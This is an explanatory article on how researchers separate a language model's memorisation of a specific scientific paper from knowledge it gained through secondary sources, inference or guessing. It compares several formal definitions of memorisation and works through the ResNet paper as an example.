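# Telling memory of a paper from general knowledge in language model answers

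## Where a correct answer about a paper can come from

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often correctly answer questions about who wrote a well-known scientific paper or what method it introduced without looking anything up. Researchers use such questions to find out whether a model memorised a paper during training. But a model may also answer correctly because it learned the fact from a survey or a course page, worked it out from the title, or guessed.

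### How a model acquires knowledge

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model works through a very large collection of documents, repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of text, a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that actually came next would have been slightly more probable. The finished model answers from its parameters, without access to the documents, and the parameters don't record which document each piece of knowledge came from.

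In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model learns individual facts. They continued training OLMo, an open model whose training data and intermediate versions are public, and added passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Each time the model was trained on a passage, the probability it gave to the right words in a test sentence jumped, then partly fell back. One condition repeated each passage ten times word for word, and another reworded it each time. Exact repetition produced larger jumps but faster forgetting, and the two conditions ended at a similar level. With rewording, the model also improved almost as much on paraphrased test sentences as on sentences copied from the passage.

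The contents of a well-known paper appear in a model's training text a few times in the original wording and far more often in other people's words. Models also recall common facts better than rare ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found this for general facts, and *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that models recall real papers better when the papers' topics take up more of the training text.

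Outsiders can rarely check whether a given paper was in a model's training data, so they usually have to question the model instead. Anthropic (2026), for example, describes the training data of its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 only in general terms, as public internet text, public and private datasets, synthetic text from other models and possibly some user data.

### Closed-book probes and the knowledge cutoff

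A probe is a question a researcher asks a model to test its knowledge. It is closed-book if the model has to answer without search, retrieval from a database or the paper's text in the prompt. The term goes back to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which compared the task to an exam that a student has to memorise the material for. The largest model tested, with 11 billion parameters, correctly answered 50.1% of the questions in a trivia test, compared with 29.1% for a version with 220 million. The paper also noted that the model made up realistic-looking answers when it was unsure.

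A closed-book test keeps outside text away from the model, but it does not show where an answer comes from. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, trained the model BART on practice questions and then tested it on new ones. On one popular question set it gave 609 correct answers, 604 of which had also been answers to practice questions. Its accuracy was 30.0% on that set and 1.5% on a set with much less overlap. Current models do not need practice questions of this kind, but a probe can still contain cues that let a model answer correctly without the relevant knowledge.

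The simplest way to rule out memory is to check the paper's date. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, and a model cannot have memorised a paper that appeared later. The cutoff is less exact than it looks, though. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a documentation page for developers, gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. It lists June 2026 for Fable 5.1 and May 2026 for Claude Opus 5.

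A model's declared knowledge cutoff can be far from the measured one. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about news events and looked for the dates at which the answers got worse. OpenAI declared a cutoff of July 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, but the model's answers got worse from September 2023, and when asked for its cutoff, it gave September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4's answers showed two drops, a partial one in February 2023 and a steep one in December 2024. *Dated Data* (2024) traces such mismatches to imperfect removal of duplicate documents and to web crawls that contain a lot of older material. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, offers a similar explanation for models that keep answering with the pre-reform divisions.

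### Three formats of probe

In a recognition probe, the model picks the right answer from a list. In *LLM-Metrics*, Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026) asked 17 models multiple-choice questions about the title, authors, method and venue of 549 computer science papers. Each question had one correct option and three or four wrong ones from the same field, so blind guessing succeeds 20 to 25% of the time. Recognition questions are easy to score, but their wording can give away the answer. The sample title question in *LLM-Metrics* states the paper's title and then asks which option is the title, so a model can answer by matching strings.

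Cued recall gives the title and asks for one fact, with no options. For example, the prompt in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) names a paper and one of its claims, tells the model not to guess, and asks for the main finding, the direction of the effect, the test statistic and the sample size. The direction can only be positive, negative or null, and the wording of the claim often reveals it. A test statistic with its degrees of freedom is much harder to guess.

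In free recall, the researcher gives the model only a paper's title and asks for everything it can say about the paper. The model has to describe the problem, the method and the findings in its own words. A person or another model then has to compare the answer with the paper, which takes more work than checking a letter or a number.

A stricter test is whether a model can reproduce a paper's wording. *PaperScorer* (2026), a study of whether models can predict which papers a conference accepts, had models continue an abstract from its title and scored the overlap with the real abstract from 0 to 1. The average was at most 0.004 in every group of papers. Free recall leaves the least room for guessing, but a low score is hard to interpret because a model may know a paper's content without being able to reproduce its words.

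### Four origins of a correct answer

A correct answer about a paper can come from the paper's own text or from a secondary source, meaning any other text that repeats the paper's contents, such as a citing paper, a survey, a tutorial or code documentation. The model can also infer the answer from the title, the problem the paper addresses or its knowledge of the field, or it can guess correctly by chance.

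A model's knowledge is paper-specific if the model has it only because a particular paper's text was in its training data. It is generalisable if the model would have it without that text, either from other texts or by working it out. A model can therefore be trained on a paper many times and still have no paper-specific knowledge of the paper's main idea, because many other documents would have taught it the same thing. The formal definitions of memorisation start from this distinction.

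A model can also learn a finding from a secondary source without learning which paper it came from. *EconCausal* (2025), a benchmark built on published results in economics and finance, gave 19 models the setting, cause and outcome of 68 findings and asked for the source. On average, closed-source models correctly named the title, at least one author and the journal in 22.7% of cases, while open-source models did so in 0.6%. The paper points out that a model that fails to name the source may still recall the finding. Such a model may well have learned the result from a review that never gave the full title.

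Guessing is right more often than people may expect when there are few possible answers and some are more common than others, so it can look like weak memory. In *PaperScorer*, when GPT-5.5 reported that it remembered whether a paper had been accepted, it was right 50 to 73% of the time. For papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, it answered "accept" in 65% of these cases. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 44%, no better than a coin toss. A model's report that it remembers a paper is therefore poor evidence that it does.

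### The ResNet paper as an example

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the residual network, or ResNet, a neural network design for recognising what is in a picture. Such networks consist of stacked layers, and adding layers had generally improved them. Beyond a certain depth, however, extra layers made networks worse, even on their own training images. This was surprising because a deeper network could in principle match a shallower one if the added layers passed their input along unchanged.

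The remedy was to add a shortcut around every few layers. A block with input x outputs y = F(x) + x, where F is the function its layers learn. To pass the input through unchanged, the layers only have to push F towards zero. The design won the 2015 ImageNet competition, and engineers have since used the same shortcut in many other kinds of network, including today's language models.

Four questions about this paper differ a great deal in how many other texts would supply the answer.

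| Question | Correct answer | Other texts that supply it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the paper propose? | Layers that learn a residual, with shortcuts that add the input back | A vast number: textbooks, tutorials, code documentation, papers on later networks |
| Who wrote it? | Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren, Jian Sun | The reference lists of most papers that cite it |
| What was its headline error on ImageNet? | 3.57% | Many, but fewer: surveys, course notes, histories of the competition |
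| What was the error of the 44-layer network on CIFAR-10? | 7.17% | Few: texts that copy the full table of results |

The first answer hardly needs a source. Shen and colleagues use ResNet to illustrate how a model can learn a method from citing papers, tutorials and code documentation without remembering any one paper. The original paper's title contains the words "residual learning" and "image recognition", and the title of *ResNet* (2025), a paper on the same network from ten years later, contains some of the same words. A model that has learned about the problem with deep networks, and that extra layers should be able to leave their input unchanged, could also infer most of the idea behind the shortcut. Other researchers published a related design, the highway network, in the same year.

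A model that correctly names a paper's four authors can't have derived the names from the title, but it may have learned them from a secondary source. The reference list of *Representation Learning on Large and Small Data* (2017), for example, gives the title and all four names in full in a single entry, and other citing papers have similar entries. The model could also have recalled only the first author, because the same four people had written at least two earlier papers together, and a model that associates their names could supply the other three.

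The headline result, 3.57%, is the share of test images for which the right label was not among the system's five best guesses. It comes from an ensemble, a combination of six networks, and appears in the abstract. Earlier results would be enough for a rough guess, since the best 2014 entry in the paper's comparison had an error of 6.66%, but not for the exact figure. The best single network had an error of 4.49% on a different set of images. A model that gives this wrong figure was probably trained on text that reports the paper's results and has confused two of them.

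CIFAR-10 is a smaller collection of images in ten classes, on which the researchers tested networks of six depths. Where a correct answer can come from depends on which of the six results the probe is about. The 110-layer network had the lowest error, 6.43%, so that is the natural figure for later papers to quote. The 1,202-layer network did worse, at 7.93%, and the paper discusses why. The 44-layer result appears in one row of one table, without comment. Secondary sources could still supply it, such as a code repository that lists the original errors beside those of its own rebuilt networks.

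A model could also infer the answer. The errors at 32 and 56 layers were 7.51% and 6.97%, and their midpoint is 7.24%, so a grader who accepts answers within a tenth of a percentage point would give credit for interpolation. Chance is less of a concern. There are about 300 two-decimal values between 6% and 9%, so a blind guess would rarely be right, though in a multiple-choice question with four options the chance rises to one in four.

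### Who needs the distinction

People who build benchmarks that ask models to predict research need to tell memory from general knowledge because a remembered result looks just like a good prediction. In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) measured how many bits of help a model needs to arrive at the main idea of a new paper (a median of 69.9 for Fable 5.1), and memory of even some of the papers would make that figure too low. Their 87 test papers date from May to September 2026, a span that begins before Fable 5.1's listed cutoff, so they screened the papers for memory as well as choosing recent ones. People who use models to grade papers, or to judge whether findings will hold up, have a similar problem because a model that recalls the verdict has not assessed the work. Whether people who measure memorisation need the distinction depends on what they want to know. Shen and colleagues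 treat correct answers as evidence of how often a paper or its contents appear in training data, so a fact learned from a tutorial counts for their purpose, but it would mislead someone trying to establish that a model was trained on the paper's own text.

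## What it means to have memorised a paper

*Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) reviewed about 120 papers on memorisation and found no universally accepted definition. Some definitions concern what a model can output, and others what it would have output after different training. The choice of definition matters a great deal for the ResNet paper, whose contents appear in a vast number of other texts, but hardly at all for a rare document that a model reproduces word for word.

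### Extractable memorisation

The most common approach is to check whether a model can continue a text. A researcher cuts a passage from the training data into a prefix p and a suffix s, gives the model the prefix, and computes the probability that it will produce the suffix. Since a model generates one token at a time, this is a product:

P(s | p) = P(t₁ | p) × P(t₂ | p, t₁) × … × P(tₖ | p, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

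where t₁ to tₖ are the tokens of the suffix. If P(s | p) is above a chosen threshold, the passage counts as extractably memorised. Prefixes and suffixes are usually 50 tokens long, or about 37 words. In a simpler version, the model always picks the likeliest next token and the researcher checks whether the output matches the suffix.

The terminology is not settled. Satvaty and colleagues call text "extractable" only if someone can obtain it without access to the training data, and "discoverable" when the prompt is the passage that precedes the text in the training data. Many other researchers call both kinds of text "extractable".

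The result also depends on the prompt. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) scored the same prefixes and suffixes with and without another document before them. It distinguishes passages that are exposed in every context, passages that an added document suppresses, and passages that are exposed only when a document is added. A low P(s | p) therefore shows only that one prompt failed to elicit the suffix.

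A high P(s | p) does not by itself show that a model has memorised a particular text. Most models will complete "Thank you for your time and" with "consideration" because the phrase is common in letters.

### Counterfactual memorisation

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, asked how much worse a model would do on a text if the text had not been in its training data. They defined the counterfactual memorisation of a training document x as

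mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x)] − E[M(A(S′), x)]

S is a random subset of the training data that includes the document x, and S′ is a random subset that excludes it. A is the training algorithm, which turns a dataset into a model, and M measures how well the model does on x. For M, Zhang and colleagues used the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. E is the average over many subsets and training runs. Averaging is necessary because two runs on the same data produce somewhat different models, and with a single pair of models the variation between runs would hide the effect of one document.

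If M is instead the share of probe questions about a paper that a model answers correctly, the formula separates generalisable knowledge from paper-specific knowledge. For example, if models trained with the paper answer 90% of the questions correctly and models trained without it answer 88%, the 88% is generalisable knowledge and the remaining two percentage points are paper-specific.

Zhang and colleagues based their counterfactual score on psychology's distinction between episodic memory of particular events and semantic memory of general facts. The score is meant to measure the episodic kind. A fact such as "Paris is a city in France" scores close to zero because removing any one document that contains it makes no difference. Repetition therefore tends to lower a text's counterfactual score, but it makes the text more extractable. Among documents with near-duplicates in one news collection,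 the correlation between the score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39. Counterfactual score and extractability are likely to differ more for papers whose contents are more widely repeated.

*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a related but stricter definition, contextual memorisation. A string counts as memorised only once the model does better on it than it could have by learning the language from the rest of the data. The threshold therefore differs for each string, and common phrases such as "Good morning" are unlikely to meet it.

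All these comparisons require retraining, which is expensive for researchers with the training data and impossible for outsiders without it.

### Prior-aware memorisation

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, looked for a substitute that needs only one trained model. They start from Bayes' rule:

P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

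The left side can be large for two reasons. The suffix may be common everywhere, so that P(s) is large, or it may be closely tied to this particular prefix, so that P(p | s) / P(p) is large. In their example, a model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" simply because that is a common placeholder name. They count only the close tie as memorisation, and so require both

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

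for chosen thresholds m and n. P(s) is the suffix's average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. Tiwari and colleagues estimated it from 5,000 such prefixes, in five trials. They prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of prefixes grows. Their bound is on the absolute error, however, and when P(s) is tiny even a small absolute error can change the ratio a lot.

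To compare the ratio with counterfactual memorisation, they trained a small GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on Wikipedia text. They chose 50 passages that each end in a name. The names range from "United States of America", which occurs about 500 times in the data, to "Starlicide", which occurs once. For each passage, they trained a baseline model from scratch on the same data without that passage. The correlation between the two measures was 0.71.

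This correlation is fairly strong, but it somewhat overstates the agreement between the scores. On a log scale, both scores start with log P(s | p) in the model trained on everything and differ only in what they subtract from it, so they would correlate to some extent even if the subtracted parts were unrelated. The relation also flattened for the most memorised passages, probably because training on a passage raises P(s) along with P(s | p). Tiwari and colleagues recommend the ratio for ranking passages and call the experiment a proof of concept. In a second experiment with more than 350 small models, they planted exact and altered copies of sentences in the training data and again found a strong correlation.

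They then applied the test to larger models, OPT and Llama, with up to 13 billion parameters. They set m at 0.01 for four-token suffixes and 0.0001 for 50-token ones, and set n at the average ratio for stock phrases such as "I look forward to hearing from you soon". In the largest models, 55 to 90% of the sequences that earlier studies would have called memorised failed the test. The 90% figure was for four-token names, many of them the names of politicians, celebrities and countries. About 40% failed even in a public set of passages that each occur only once in the training data. The share that failed generally rose with model size.

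If a passage fails the test, its ratio is no higher than for stock phrases, but the model may still have memorised it. Tiwari and colleagues point out that a threshold chosen this way does not guarantee any particular error rate. They also tested only base models, which have had no training as assistants. Such training changes the probabilities that a model assigns to text, so the random prefixes would no longer be representative. This matters for probes about papers, which researchers usually put to chatbots.

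### Applying the ratio to papers

For a question about a paper, the prefix becomes the question and the suffix becomes the answer a:

R = P(a | question with the paper named) / P(a | same question without the name)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is asked which image collection the ResNet paper used for its main results, and it answers "ImageNet" with probability 0.95. Asked the same about an unnamed 2015 paper on image recognition, it might still answer "ImageNet" with probability 0.6, so R is about 1.6. For the error of the 44-layer network on CIFAR-10, the probability of the correct answer might be 0.2 with the paper's name and 0.002 without it. R is then 100, even though the model usually gets this question wrong. Since no probability exceeds 1, R can never be larger than 1 / P(a | no name). If the model would give the answer 60% of the time without the name, R can't exceed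 about 1.7, however well the model remembers the paper.

The version of the question without the paper's name should keep the topic and year and omit only what identifies the paper. If it also omits the topic, R will be high for any paper whose title describes its method, because the title alone makes the answer more likely.

Even then, a high R shows only that the model connects this paper with this answer, not where the connection comes from. Hardly any model would list the four ResNet authors without the title, so R is very large for the authorship question even if the model learned the names from reference lists. The ratio is good at filtering out guesses and common answers but poor at ruling out secondary sources. The original measure has the same gap, because a random prefix accounts for how common a suffix is in general but not for what the model could have learned about this prefix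 from other documents.

### Memorisation relative to a baseline

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim of memorisation is valid only relative to a baseline of general predictability. The baseline is the probability that the same model gives to comparable text that was not in its training data.

The simplest example from Cooper and colleagues is a prompt that contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it. OLMo 2 32B exactly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from after its cutoff, so its success on the first set is not evidence of memorisation. Another example is a published method that searches for a short string of tokens that makes a model output a target sentence, and treats success as a sign of memorisation. Using a slightly loosened version, they got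 Llama 2 13B to produce a famous line by hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training.

Their remedy is a matched comparison. The researcher collects N control passages that were not in the training data but have the same source, format and length as the passage in question, and scores them all in the same way. The passage's p-value is

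p̂ = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

The researcher claims memorisation only if p̂ is no larger than a false-positive rate chosen in advance. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, for example, the passage must score higher than the fifth-highest control. Anything that makes all text easier to produce, such as a request to repeat it, also raises the controls' scores, so the passage needs a higher score to pass. The false-positive rate is guaranteed only if the controls are comparable to the passage and were absent from the training data.

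Cooper and colleagues warn against relying on short matches. They gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them exactly. It produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of passages from the training data and 1.84% of passages from after the cutoff. The second figure is the false-positive rate, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary predictability. For 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the probability threshold for counting a continuation as memorised was above 0.95 for ten tokens and below one in 100,000 for 50 tokens.

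Answers to questions about papers are nearly always short, such as a few names, a number or a phrase, so a model can sometimes guess them. A correct answer is therefore little evidence of memorisation until the researcher knows how often the model would be right about comparable papers it has never seen. Length is only a rough guide, though, because some short answers are much harder to guess than others.

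For a single document there is no population of passages to sample, so Cooper and colleagues compared whole books with later books by the same authors. They counted a 50-token passage as memorised if Llama 3.1 70B gave it a higher probability than any passage of that length in the later book, after removing quotations from older works. The model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* by this measure. The threshold ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ depending on the book. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to appear, so no user would see it. Only 12.3% of the novel could be obtained word for word within 100,000 attempts. They therefore propose calling text extractably memorised only if it passes the matched comparison and someone could realistically get the model to produce it.

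So a model can retain a clear trace of a text that it will practically never output. The near-zero overlap with real abstracts in *PaperScorer*, for example, does not show that training left no trace of them.

Zhang and colleagues compare models with and without the text in their training data, Tiwari and colleagues compare prompts, and Cooper and colleagues compare texts. They also disagree about how strongly a completed passage indicates memorisation. Tiwari and colleagues consider it weak evidence, citing experiments in which models completed text that was not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that the training data still contained near-duplicates of the text, and that a model trained on a near-duplicate has in effect been trained on the text. Who is right depends partly on whether a near-duplicate counts as the same text.

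### What "without the paper" means

The counterfactual formula removes x from the training data, but a published paper is not a single item that someone can delete. Tiwari and colleagues removed one passage from one place and left in every other mention of the same name. Zhang and colleagues removed a whole document, though near-duplicates of it could remain. Cooper and colleagues treat a text as absent only if the training data contained nothing within a chosen distance of it.

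The widest removal comes from copyright theory. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) describes a network of works in which an arrow runs from work c to work w if w stems from c. For a dataset D and a set of arrows E, it defines

scrub(D, c) = {w ∈ D : (c, w) ∉ E}

which is the dataset without c and everything that stems from it. The arrows stand for dependencies that matter in copyright law, which protects the wording of a work and not its ideas. To study what a model knows about a paper, a researcher would need more arrows, including ones to tutorials, code documentation and later papers that took only the idea.

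In practice, nobody can identify exactly which training data gives a model its knowledge of a particular character. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own photographs of the character. It is just as easy to remove too much. To eliminate Spiderman, a developer could delete everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, but the model would also lose a great deal that has nothing to do with Spiderman.

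A model trained without the ResNet paper itself might lack only details such as the 44-layer error. Deleting every text derived from the paper as well would remove most of the later literature on image recognition and much of the writing about language models, which use the same shortcut. A model trained on the rest would know less about neural networks in general, so the difference would measure the paper's influence on its field, which is not what most people mean by remembering a paper.

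A researcher could usefully stop at one of several points in between, deleting all copies and versions of the paper, those plus the texts that quote it, or all of these plus the texts that mention it by name. The score can be quite different at each point, so the claim that "the model does no better with the paper than without it" is incomplete unless the researcher says what was removed.

### Four test cases

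The table applies the definitions to the question of what method a paper proposes. Its first results column adapts extractable memorisation by replacing the suffix with the right answer.

| Case | Is the right answer probable? | Difference if only the document is removed | Difference if derived texts are removed too | Ratio with and without the paper's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model saw only tutorials | Yes | Zero | Large | High if the tutorials name the paper |
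| A survey quotes the paper | Yes | Small | Large | High |
| The model saw the paper once and forgot it | No | About zero | About zero | About 1 |
| Another group invented the method independently | Yes, if the title hints at it | Small | Small | Low if the topic suggests the method |

In the tutorial case, the paper was never in the training data, so the model has no paper-specific knowledge. The ratio depends on whether the tutorials that explain the method also cite the paper. If they do, the model learns to connect the two. Otherwise, the paper's name adds little, even though the model knows the method equally well.

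The survey case shows a flaw in removing one document at a time. If the same sentence is in both the paper and the survey, the model can learn it from either one. Each document therefore gets a score near zero, even though removing both would prevent the model from memorising the sentence. Zhang and colleagues suspect that something like this explains the low scores of a news commentary site that often quotes other outlets. A matched comparison would probably identify the sentence correctly as training text, but it would not show which document supplied it.

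When a model has seen a paper once and forgotten it, every measure classifies the paper as "not memorised". That is accurate for the finished model, but it doesn't show that the paper was absent from the training data. Forgetting may also be incomplete. One study that Satvaty and colleagues review found that forgetting levels off and that larger models retain more, so a more sensitive measure might still find a trace.

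The case is different when two groups invent the same method independently. Even the wide removal of the first group's paper leaves the second group's in place, because the second does not stem from the first. Highway networks and ResNet, related designs from the same year, come close to this case. A model could learn the method from the second paper and then recognise it in the title of the first. Its knowledge would then be generalisable, and both differences would be small, as they should be. Copyright law similarly treats independent creation as a defence against a claim of copying. In practice the two lines of work soon mix, because later authors read and cite both papers.

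### Matching the definition to the purpose

Someone who audits a benchmark for contamination wants to know whether a model could have learned the answers in training, and the source hardly matters. If a hundred web pages repeat a test question with its solution, each page may have a counterfactual score near zero, but the question is still useless as a test. The relevant comparison is with a model trained on no text that states the answer, whether or not that text derives from the paper. For a benchmark on predicting research results, an independent study that reached the same result first would spoil the question just as much.

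A claim that a particular document was in the training data needs much narrower evidence. The most direct evidence is counterfactual memorisation with only that document removed, but outsiders can rarely measure it. The best substitute is usually a long passage that nobody else has quoted, scored against matched controls. A correct description of the method is almost no evidence, and a correct author list isn't much better. A negative result doesn't show that the document was absent, because a document can be in the training data without leaving a measurable effect.

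In copyright disputes, a paper's wording matters more than its ideas, and it may also matter whether ordinary users could get the model to reproduce that wording. The stricter definition by Cooper and colleagues covers both points. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* notes that removing someone's records may satisfy a request to delete personal data without preventing the model from producing the same information. For example, a model that has learned how phone numbers work could still generate a deleted one.

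The prior-aware ratio is most useful for sorting large numbers of passages when retraining the model is not feasible. It helps identify passages that deserve a closer look, but it cannot show where the model learned them.

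## How a model can answer without having read the paper

A model can correctly answer a question about a paper it never trained on by using secondary sources, inference or cues in the question. Researchers have mostly studied these routes with general facts and with experiments, so applying their results to questions about papers relies partly on analogy.

### Secondary sources

Chang and colleagues found that models learn a fact about as well from rewordings as from exact copies. So recall should depend on how often the fact appears across all the training text, regardless of who wrote it.

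*Predictable Confabulations* tested a version of this idea. The researchers asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the scholarly index OpenAlex, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked 8,913 references against bibliographic databases, comparing the title, authors, year, venue and identifier. Each reference received a score between 0 and 1 for accuracy, which the researchers multiplied by a rating of its relevance to the topic. For 16 dense models (models that use all their parameters for every token), the scores followed an S-shaped curve:

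quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. By this formula, a model with 70 billion parameters scores about 0.25 on a topic with a thousand works and 0.57 on a topic with a million. Making the model ten times larger raises the score as much as making the literature more than a thousand times larger. Across 384 combinations of model and topic, size alone explains 42% of the variance, and adding topic frequency raises this to 60%.

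The researchers offer superposition as a possible explanation for the curve. This is the idea that a network stores more facts than it has separate directions to store them in, so the facts overlap and interfere. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger network reduces the interference. The researchers do not claim to have derived the curve from superposition, and other explanations could produce a similar shape. Still, scores tended to rise with topic frequency in 37 of the 38 models. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on the dropout topic.

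A high score on a topic does not mean that a model knows any particular paper about it, because the models could choose which ten references to give and presumably chose the ones they knew best. S also measures two things, since a larger literature repeats its main facts more often and contains more facts to learn. Within topics, smaller models mostly recalled only heavily cited works, which fits the idea that repetition matters for single papers too.

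Nor does a correlation prove that frequency causes recall. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to isolate the causal effect without retraining the models. They drew a graph of what influences what, from facts in the world through the training text to the model's answer, and used it to decide which variables Z to hold constant:

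P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

Here X is a feature of the training text, Y is the model's answer, and do(X) means setting the feature to a chosen value instead of observing it. The features were whether a full statement of the fact appears in the text, which answer appears most often with a phrase such as "was born in", and which answer appears most often with the subject, regardless of what the sentence is about. Elazar and colleagues found significant effects in the 32 models they examined. The estimates depend on the causal graph being right, and the researchers drew it from their own assumptions.

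A model can answer correctly without having learned the fact in question, simply because two terms often appear together. For example, "ResNet" and "ImageNet" appear together very often, so a model that relied on this association alone would correctly say that the ResNet paper's headline result was on ImageNet. It would also say that the paper's 1,202-layer network was trained on ImageNet, which is wrong because that network was trained on CIFAR-10.

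### Why frequency cannot identify the source

Suppose that the ResNet paper's headline error appears 1,001 times in a model's training data, once in the paper and 1,000 times elsewhere. If the curve for topics also held for single facts, removing the paper would change the predicted score by less than 0.0001, which is too little to measure. If a detail appeared only in the paper, removing the paper would leave no statement of it, and the model could only infer or guess. The same total can therefore include very different contributions from the paper, and a correct answer about a frequently stated fact is almost no evidence of whether the paper was in the training data.

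Access to the training data would not fully solve the problem, because a heavily cited paper usually has both more secondary sources and more copies of its own text, such as a preprint, a journal version and uploads to course websites. If models recall such papers better, either the secondary sources or the extra copies could be the reason.

Papers are more informative if they are famous but their text never entered the training data, perhaps because it was only ever available behind a paywall, or if they are freely available but nobody has discussed them. In the first case, what the model knows about the paper must have come from elsewhere. In the second, secondary sources can't explain a correct answer, though inference still can. Outsiders can look for papers of both kinds, but they can seldom be sure that a paywalled text was absent from the training data, since authors often post their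 own copies.

### From the problem to the method

Models can also work out what a paper probably did. Researchers tested how often a model arrives at a paper's method when it knows only the problem, using 1,214 papers accepted at ICLR 2025. A language model first rewrote each abstract as a problem statement that left out the solution. The model under test then proposed a solution without any search and revised it after several rounds of criticism. Another model judged whether the proposal would solve the problem and whether it strictly matched the published method.

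The best of the three models tested, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 74% of the problems but strictly rediscovered the published solution for only 19%. With a different model as the judge, the figures were 84% and 18%. Most research problems evidently have several workable solutions, and a paper presents one of them. In a smaller study on papers submitted to ICLR 2026, experts judged GPT-OSS-120B's proposal the better solution more often than the published one. However, the experts agreed with each other only moderately, and nobody implemented the proposals.

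The 19% is a useful rough estimate of how often a model could describe a paper's approach without having seen the paper. It may be too high because some of the matches may come from memory. Most ICLR 2025 papers became public after GPT-OSS-120B's declared cutoff, but some had already appeared as preprints. The estimate may also be too low for a typical probe, which gives the model the paper's title. Titles often hint at the method, while the problem statements in this experiment were meant to leave it out, so a model that sees the title would probably do better.

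Some problem statements hinted at the method. One was about building a memory model for hierarchical data, given that Euclidean representations distort deep trees. The published answer was to extend a known type of memory network to hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which trees fit well. GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller Mistral-24B both proposed this. A non-Euclidean geometry is a natural thing to try once the problem statement attributes the distortion to Euclidean geometry, even if the idea sounds creative.

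One paper sped up AI agents that have to wait for one action to finish before starting the next. It borrowed a technique from computer processors, which guess the next instruction and start on it early. Both models missed this and suggested more ordinary measures, such as storing earlier results for reuse. Another paper used networks modelled on biological neurons to make predictions about graphs more reliable, but the models proposed standard statistical methods. A correct description of either approach would be better evidence of memory than a correct description of the hyperbolic one.

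A related test, which scored research plans written by models against criteria from experts, shows the limits of inference within a single project. On machine learning problems, the models' own criteria covered about 70% of the experts' criteria. The rest were mostly specific to the project, such as a named technique, a constraint of the field or a check on a particular benchmark.

### Predicting the results

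Results are generally harder to infer than approaches. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology that were published after 31 March 2025. Each question describes an experiment and what the researchers measured, and the task is to predict the outcome. Fifteen models without web access answered between 14 and 26% of the questions correctly. Human experts, who received questions in their own fields, answered about 20% correctly.

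Even these figures overstate how much the models could infer. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice, mostly with three or four options, so guessing on those alone would get at least 10% of the whole set right. The models did best on multiple-choice questions, worse on questions that asked for a description, and worst on questions that asked for a number. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from the multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell for nearly all models, so part of the models' apparent skill lay in recognising the most plausible option.

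Some of the questions illustrate the difference between directions and amounts. One asks what happens to a beam of cold rubidium atoms when the researchers increase the trap's laser power. A physicist could plausibly reason out the answer, which is that more atoms flow but their temperature hardly changes. Another asks how far the output of a lithium niobate light modulator drifts in 16 minutes. The accepted range of 7.2 to 8.8 decibels would be hard to derive from the description.

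A model or a person may be able to infer an exact number in a paper without having read it if an earlier study measured nearly the same thing. One question was about a ratio that the STAR experiment measured in collisions of gold nuclei. The accepted range was 0.25 to 0.40. A human expert answered 0.4, citing a value of about 0.4 from an earlier phase of the same experiment. If a model had given this answer in a memory probe, a researcher might well have concluded that it had trained on the new paper.

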